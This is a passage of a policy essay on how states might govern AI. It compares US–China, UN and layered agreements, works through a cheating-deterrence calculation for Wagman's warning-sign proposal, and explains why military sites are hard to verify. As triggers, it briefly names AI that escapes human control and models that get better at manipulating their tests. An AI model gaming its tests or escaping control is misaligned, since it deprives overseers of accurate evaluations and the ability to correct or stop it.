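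None of these methods is a safe way to coerce the United States or China. Either could absorb most sanctions and impose its own in return, and both have nuclear weapons. These two countries, which are also the best able to pressure others, would therefore have to comply largely by choice.

### Two powers, the UN, or several agreements

A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all the frontier developers and require only two governments to agree, but it would not bind any haven. The Tribune objects that the two governments could also use it to try to make rules for the other 191 UN members. It says their competition for customers may limit any collusion, and urges countries such as India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the terms between themselves.

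A UN institution would have a better claim to speak for everyone, and could approach havens without appearing to act for their rivals. Chatham House doubts it would achieve much. UN bodies often decide by consensus, which allows reluctant members to weaken a text, and most have little power to enforce their decisions. At the General Assembly in September, the day after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN much the same a year earlier.

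China's foreign minister, by contrast, has called for an AI institution within the UN. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* reports that China also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 28 other countries in Shanghai in July 2026. India has joined neither this organization nor the Call. A country that dislikes one set of rules may soon be able to choose another.

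Countries may not have to choose between global and selective agreements. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that the right membership depends on the aim, the kind of AI, and whether states want to control its development or its use. Nuclear governance already combines both types of agreement. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while smaller groups have accepted stricter inspections, coordinated their exports or agreed to intercept suspicious shipments. States can join some of these arrangements without accepting all of them.

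For AI, the United States and China could agree on training limits, the main chip-producing states on exports, and as many countries as possible on banning AI-made biological weapons. Failure in one set of talks need not stop the others. If superintelligence is the main concern, a weakness of this approach is that countries could join the easy agreements, claim credit and avoid the limit on training.

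Trager proposes a new international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance. Like the Financial Action Task Force, it could work without a treaty, so it could start sooner than a UN agency.

Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis, once inaction has become worse than agreement. The history of nuclear export rules supports this. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and within about a year seven supplier countries, including Cold War rivals the United States and the Soviet Union, began to coordinate what they would sell. By then it was too late to stop India from getting the bomb.

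### Can a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, believes that the United States and China can restrain AI without trusting each other or sharing many values. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that neither would benefit from AI that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. She proposes that they agree on warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit. Such signs would include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done without people, or models that get better at manipulating their tests. If the signs appeared and safeguards were lagging, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

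She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating so easy to detect, and so costly, that each government complies out of self-interest. A simple calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *L* if the other side caught it in time, which happens with probability *d*. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, so it does better to comply if

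*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the gain and loss are equal, a detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the loss, the rate has to exceed 91%. A leader who expects the winner to dominate the world would therefore need to be almost certain of getting caught. But leaders who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have no reason to cheat, even without inspections. Wagman's proposal works best for leaders between these extremes, who fear an accident but would still like to win.

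It would also need precise triggers, including a threshold for what counts as a "rapid rise". The evidence would come mostly from inside the companies, and a government that wanted to continue could dispute the measurement for months.

Sceptics can reply that governments in a race will exempt whatever matters most to them, starting with their own companies. The chip rule of November 2026 exempted companies with American headquarters. That exemption made sense in a rule about Chinese access, but each side would seek a similar one in a treaty. Governments can also relax a rule without changing its text. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that informal negotiations ended the June order to Anthropic, along with limits that the White House had reportedly sought on OpenAI's next model. China would have had no way to know what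 the companies had promised in return.

Military exemptions, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, are harder to avoid. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such exemption, but it also has no inspections. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly within an organisation that claimed to be civilian.

In Wagman's scheme, *d* would be close to zero for anything done inside a closed military site. Negotiators could try to solve this by tracking chips from the factory and capping how many each army could keep out of inspectors' sight. But about 32 H100s running for a year could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. No major army is likely to accept a cap that low, and a higher one would leave enough chips for a forbidden training run.
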